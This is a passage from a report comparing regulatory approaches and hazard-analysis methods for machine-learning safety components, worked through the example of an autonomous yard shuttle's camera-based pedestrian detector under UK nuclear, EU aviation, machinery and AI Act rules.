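| Hazard identification | Challenges each model with guide words or similar prompts | "Less" applied to the camera's data; "too much trust" applied to the supervisor |
| Acceptance and monitoring | Judges the risks and decides when to repeat the analysis | Repeat it after a new kind of error or a change to the yard |

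The procedure uses parts of several methods in this report. Its guide words for data flows come from HAZOP, and it suggests STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, for control relationships. Scoping needs only a concept and preliminary design documents, so a team could start at TRL 2.

But Adelard leaves the most difficult part to future research: a set of guide words for AI-specific problems, and the question of how far techniques such as HAZOP can be adapted. A team that follows the advice now has to invent its own guide words, and its hazard list will depend on how good they are.

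Adelard offers a way to organise the search. It calls unwanted AI behaviours "pathologies" and separates each one from its causes and symptoms. For example, the pathology might be that the camera model has learned to detect vests. The cause is a set of training images in which everybody wears one, and a symptom is that the shuttle brakes for a vest on a fence. Some pathologies have no visible symptom. When the camera model misses somebody, its output is the same as for an empty road.

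Teams often address such problems by having a person supervise the machine. Adelard accepts this only if the person can recognise the danger and act in time. Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 10 km/h when a worker steps out 10 metres ahead and the camera model misses her. The shuttle needs 2.7 metres to stop, so the supervisor has about 2.6 seconds to notice her and press the button, and less if the radio link is slow. That might be enough time for a supervisor who is watching the right screen, but not for one who is on the telephone. A safety case that relies on the button should include evidence about which is more common.

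Adelard's report is advice to the regulator, ONR, but Adelard does not expect ONR to fill the gaps alone. Its companion document, *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), says that progress depends heavily on research elsewhere in the nuclear and AI industries because the technology is still immature.

### What a sandbox can settle

ONR tried its sandbox on two AI applications in 2023, then ran a larger project and published the findings in May (ONR, 2026). Over seven months, nuclear and other regulators met companies including Rolls-Royce Submarines, Sellafield and the builder of the Hinkley Point C power station. They examined two uses of supervised learning to interpret images, so the project is unusually relevant to a camera model, although neither use involved a shuttle.

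The participants found no fundamental reason why the proposed concepts would be incompatible with existing regulation. This is a modest result, because a compatible concept can still fail to meet the rules when tested. ONR also concluded that its goal-setting approach suits AI, but a regulator may be biased toward its own framework, and two applications are limited evidence.

One of the project's stated aims was to accelerate the deployment of AI, and an inspector who has helped to shape a design may find it harder to reject. ONR addresses this tension by giving later decisions to an independent team and by stating that the findings are not a formal regulatory position. A developer therefore cannot cite a favourable sandbox discussion as evidence in its safety case, but it does learn which claims regulators questioned while changing the design is still cheap.

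ONR also says that where uncertainty remains, it may be appropriate to add protective measures during commissioning and early operation, until people understand the risks better. For the shuttle, these might be an onboard attendant with an emergency stop and a temporary fence along the route. The team could remove them later if the operating record justified it.

### Aviation: objectives, with suggested ways to meet them

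The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, has published a 283-page concept paper for developers who want to use machine learning in aviation. It sets objectives and, where practicable, suggests means of compliance. Its topics include safety assessment, data management, human factors and "learning assurance", which means showing that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected well enough for the model to meet its requirements.

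The paper covers Level 1 AI, which assists a person, and Level 2 AI, which works with a person as a team. EASA left Level 3, advanced automation, for later. An aircraft system as independent as the shuttle's emergency braking would probably belong in Level 3, so its developers would find much of the guidance useful but could not assume it was sufficient.

EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance. However, EASA may refer to the material during a certification project in a Certification Review Item, a document that records how the agency and the applicant will deal with a particular issue. The paper therefore gives applicants an early indication of what the agency is likely to expect. EASA moved towards formal rules in November 2025, when it opened a consultation on proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

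The concept paper also contains examples in which developers partially applied the guidance, including a visual landing system from Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing. These examples check that developers can meet the objectives. EASA would still need a comparison or a record of operation to establish that meeting them makes an aircraft safer.

EASA adjusts the objectives to the risk and the level of AI, so a minor planning aid needs less evidence than a landing system. The objectives describe what an applicant should be able to show for approval, but a research team with a prototype does not yet have most of that evidence. The team has to work out for itself which objectives it can address at TRL 3 and which have to wait. The NLR framework may help with this.

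### Machinery and road vehicles

The shuttle would probably count as machinery in the EU because it is not an aircraft and stays off public roads. The Machinery Regulation of 2023 is due to apply from 20 January 2027, including to a company that builds a machine for its own use. The manufacturer must determine the machine's limits, identify the hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, and then remove or reduce them, repeating the process as needed. The regulation does not prescribe FMEA, STPA or any other technique for these steps.

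It goes further than older machinery law on learning systems. The manufacturer must consider foreseeable hazards that could arise as a machine's behaviour evolves after release. For safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, an outside body must also assess conformity. The wording leaves it unclear whether a camera model that stops learning before release counts as self-evolving, and the answer determines whether the team needs an outside assessor. It is worth asking an assessment body about this at TRL 4, because an assessor brought in only at the end may reject an architecture that the team can no longer practically change.

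Standards offer more technical help. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024 on functional safety and AI, sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** developers can apply existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that would give the system the properties it needs.
- **Class III:** nobody has identified a sufficient set of methods.

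The shuttle's camera model would most plausibly be in Class II, with tests on site images and an independent bumper sensor among the additional measures. If the model also chose the shuttle's speed and route, the team might have to place it in Class III and rely on other parts of the vehicle for safety. The classification is useful early because the team can make it before training anything. But two teams could easily disagree on whether the additional measures are sufficient. The document is also only a technical report, so it contains no requirements that an inspector could enforce. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them.

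For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI across the whole development cycle, from safety requirements and data to monitoring in use. It builds on the car industry's standards for hazards caused by faults and, through ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without a fault. Developers have to analyse the AI system's safety and construct an assurance argument, which is close to a safety case for the AI. They can choose the analysis that suits their system. The shuttle's developers could use the document voluntarily, since pedestrians in a yard are much like pedestrians on a road, although they lack a car maker's resources for collecting data.

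### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies across these sectors, but it leaves most of the detailed requirements for aircraft and road vehicles to those sectors' own rules. It places its main safety duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products that need a third-party conformity assessment.

Such a provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and takes measures against them. It must also test the system before release, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds it defined beforehand.

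The last requirement comes closest to prescribing a method. A shuttle team that ran 299 encounters and found one miss could not then change its target to 1 in 50. But the Act does not set the threshold. Choosing 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000 would cut the required testing by about 99%, so a provider under pressure to finish has a strong reason to judge the looser threshold appropriate.

"Reasonably foreseeable" also leaves a gap for emergent behaviour. A provider could argue that nobody would have foreseen a model that detects vests. That argument weakens as such shortcuts become better known. A record of the team's exploratory tests would show whether the team had looked for them.

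The Act does not cover research, testing and development before release, so the shuttle's developers can train models and stage encounters in a laboratory without meeting its requirements. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, so a trial among workers doing their jobs needs a legal check first, even if the team still considers the shuttle a research prototype. Having no customers does not exempt the company either, because a developer's own first use of a system for its intended purpose counts as putting it into service.

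The Act also provides for sandboxes, where a developer can train and test a system under a regulator's supervision before release. Participants receive an exit report they can use when they seek approval. They remain liable for any harm they cause, but do not face administrative fines under the Act if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. A sandbox discussion under the Act therefore carries more formal weight than one with ONR.

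As adopted, the Act would have applied to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A team should check the current consolidated text before planning a release around them. The hazards don't depend on the timetable, so the team has little reason to postpone the analysis itself.

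### British proposals for evidence before release

Britain has no equivalent law for the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in the country's safeguards. Two equally important ones are the absence of safety evidence before release and the lack of any definition of acceptable harm. Even if a developer has excellent evidence that a system fails once in 10,000 uses, nobody can say whether that is good enough until someone sets a limit.

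At hearings, developers assured the House of Commons select committee that they would not release unsafe models. But companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

The committee wants ministers to decide which risks are acceptable and a new regulator to enforce the limits. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. The regulator could pause risky training or testing and delay or prohibit deployment. As the Society for Computers & Law summarises them, the proposals specify who must supply evidence and who may check it, but not which assessment method to use.

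Safeguards that apply during development would involve a regulator much earlier than product approval does. They would also need a workable definition of material change, because the committee proposes a new assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use change materially. If every retraining counted, a team that retrains weekly would face 52 assessments a year, but a developer allowed to decide alone what counts could avoid them altogether. One solution is to agree on some changes in advance, as American medical device makers do with predetermined change control plans.

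These are recommendations to the government, not law. They are aimed at systems far more capable than a pedestrian detector, so the shuttle's developers would probably never deal with the new regulator.

### A prescribed method or a free choice

Put side by side, the rules and guides are specific about results and leave most of the choice of method to the developer:

| Rule or guide | Status | What the developer has to show | Choice of hazard analysis |
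|---|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear regulation | In force | Risks are ALARP, in a safety case | Free |
| Adelard's four phases | Advice | Hazards of the whole system, seen from several viewpoints | Partly guided |
| EASA's concept paper | Guidance, not definitive | Objectives suited to the risk and level of AI | Builds on existing aviation practice |
| Machinery Regulation | Due to apply from January 2027 | Risks assessed and reduced | Free |
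| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Information only | Nothing compulsory | Free |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Safety analysis and an assurance argument | Free |
| EU AI Act | Applies in stages | Risk management, and tests against limits set beforehand | Free |

Prescribing one method would make a regulator's work easier. Suppose ten companies submit shuttles, all using the same FMEA template. If nine list low sun as a cause of missed pedestrians and one does not, a reviewer can spot the omission in minutes. If one company submits an FMEA, another an STPA and a third a long prose argument, the reviewer must first work out which parts correspond. Small developers would also benefit, because they would know what to prepare and would not need to pay a consultant to defend their choice of method.

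Comparable files can still be wrong in the same way. If the required template started from component failures, all ten companies could complete it correctly and leave out the worker who crouches below the camera's view. ICAO's smoke control example suggests how much a fixed process can miss. A team could also adjust a required score to avoid acting on a risk. If the regulator demanded action on every risk priority number above 100, the team could lower the number for the missed pedestrian from 400 to 100 by changing the detection score from 8 to 2.

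Machine learning adds a further objection. Adelard warns that AI development methods vary so much and change so fast that any definition of good practice may soon be out of date. A regulator needs years to amend a rule, and a team that had to follow an obsolete one would do the work twice, once to comply and once for its own purposes.

If teams can choose their own assessment method, they can pick one that fits the system and its stage of development, but the reviewer then has to judge the choice of method as well as the result. That takes expertise that regulators often lack in a new field, and ONR names technical skills among the main lessons of its sandbox. Free choice also makes it easier for a developer to present a weak analysis persuasively.

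EASA's approach lies between the two. An applicant can follow a means of compliance that the agency has suggested or, as is general practice in aviation, propose another and justify it. It seems fair to put that burden on whoever departs from the default, but a small company will nearly always take the default because arguing for an alternative takes time and might fail. The default then works much like a prescriptive rule, so the agency has to keep it current.

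For early stages, the better argument is for standardising what teams submit and letting them choose the method. A regulator could ask every team at TRL 4 for the intended operating domain, the hazards, the assumptions behind each safety target, and the claims that still lack evidence. Teams can extract all of these from an STPA, a HAZOP or a preliminary safety case, and reviewers could compare them across companies. Being free to choose a method is not a good reason for developers to set their own limits on acceptable risk.
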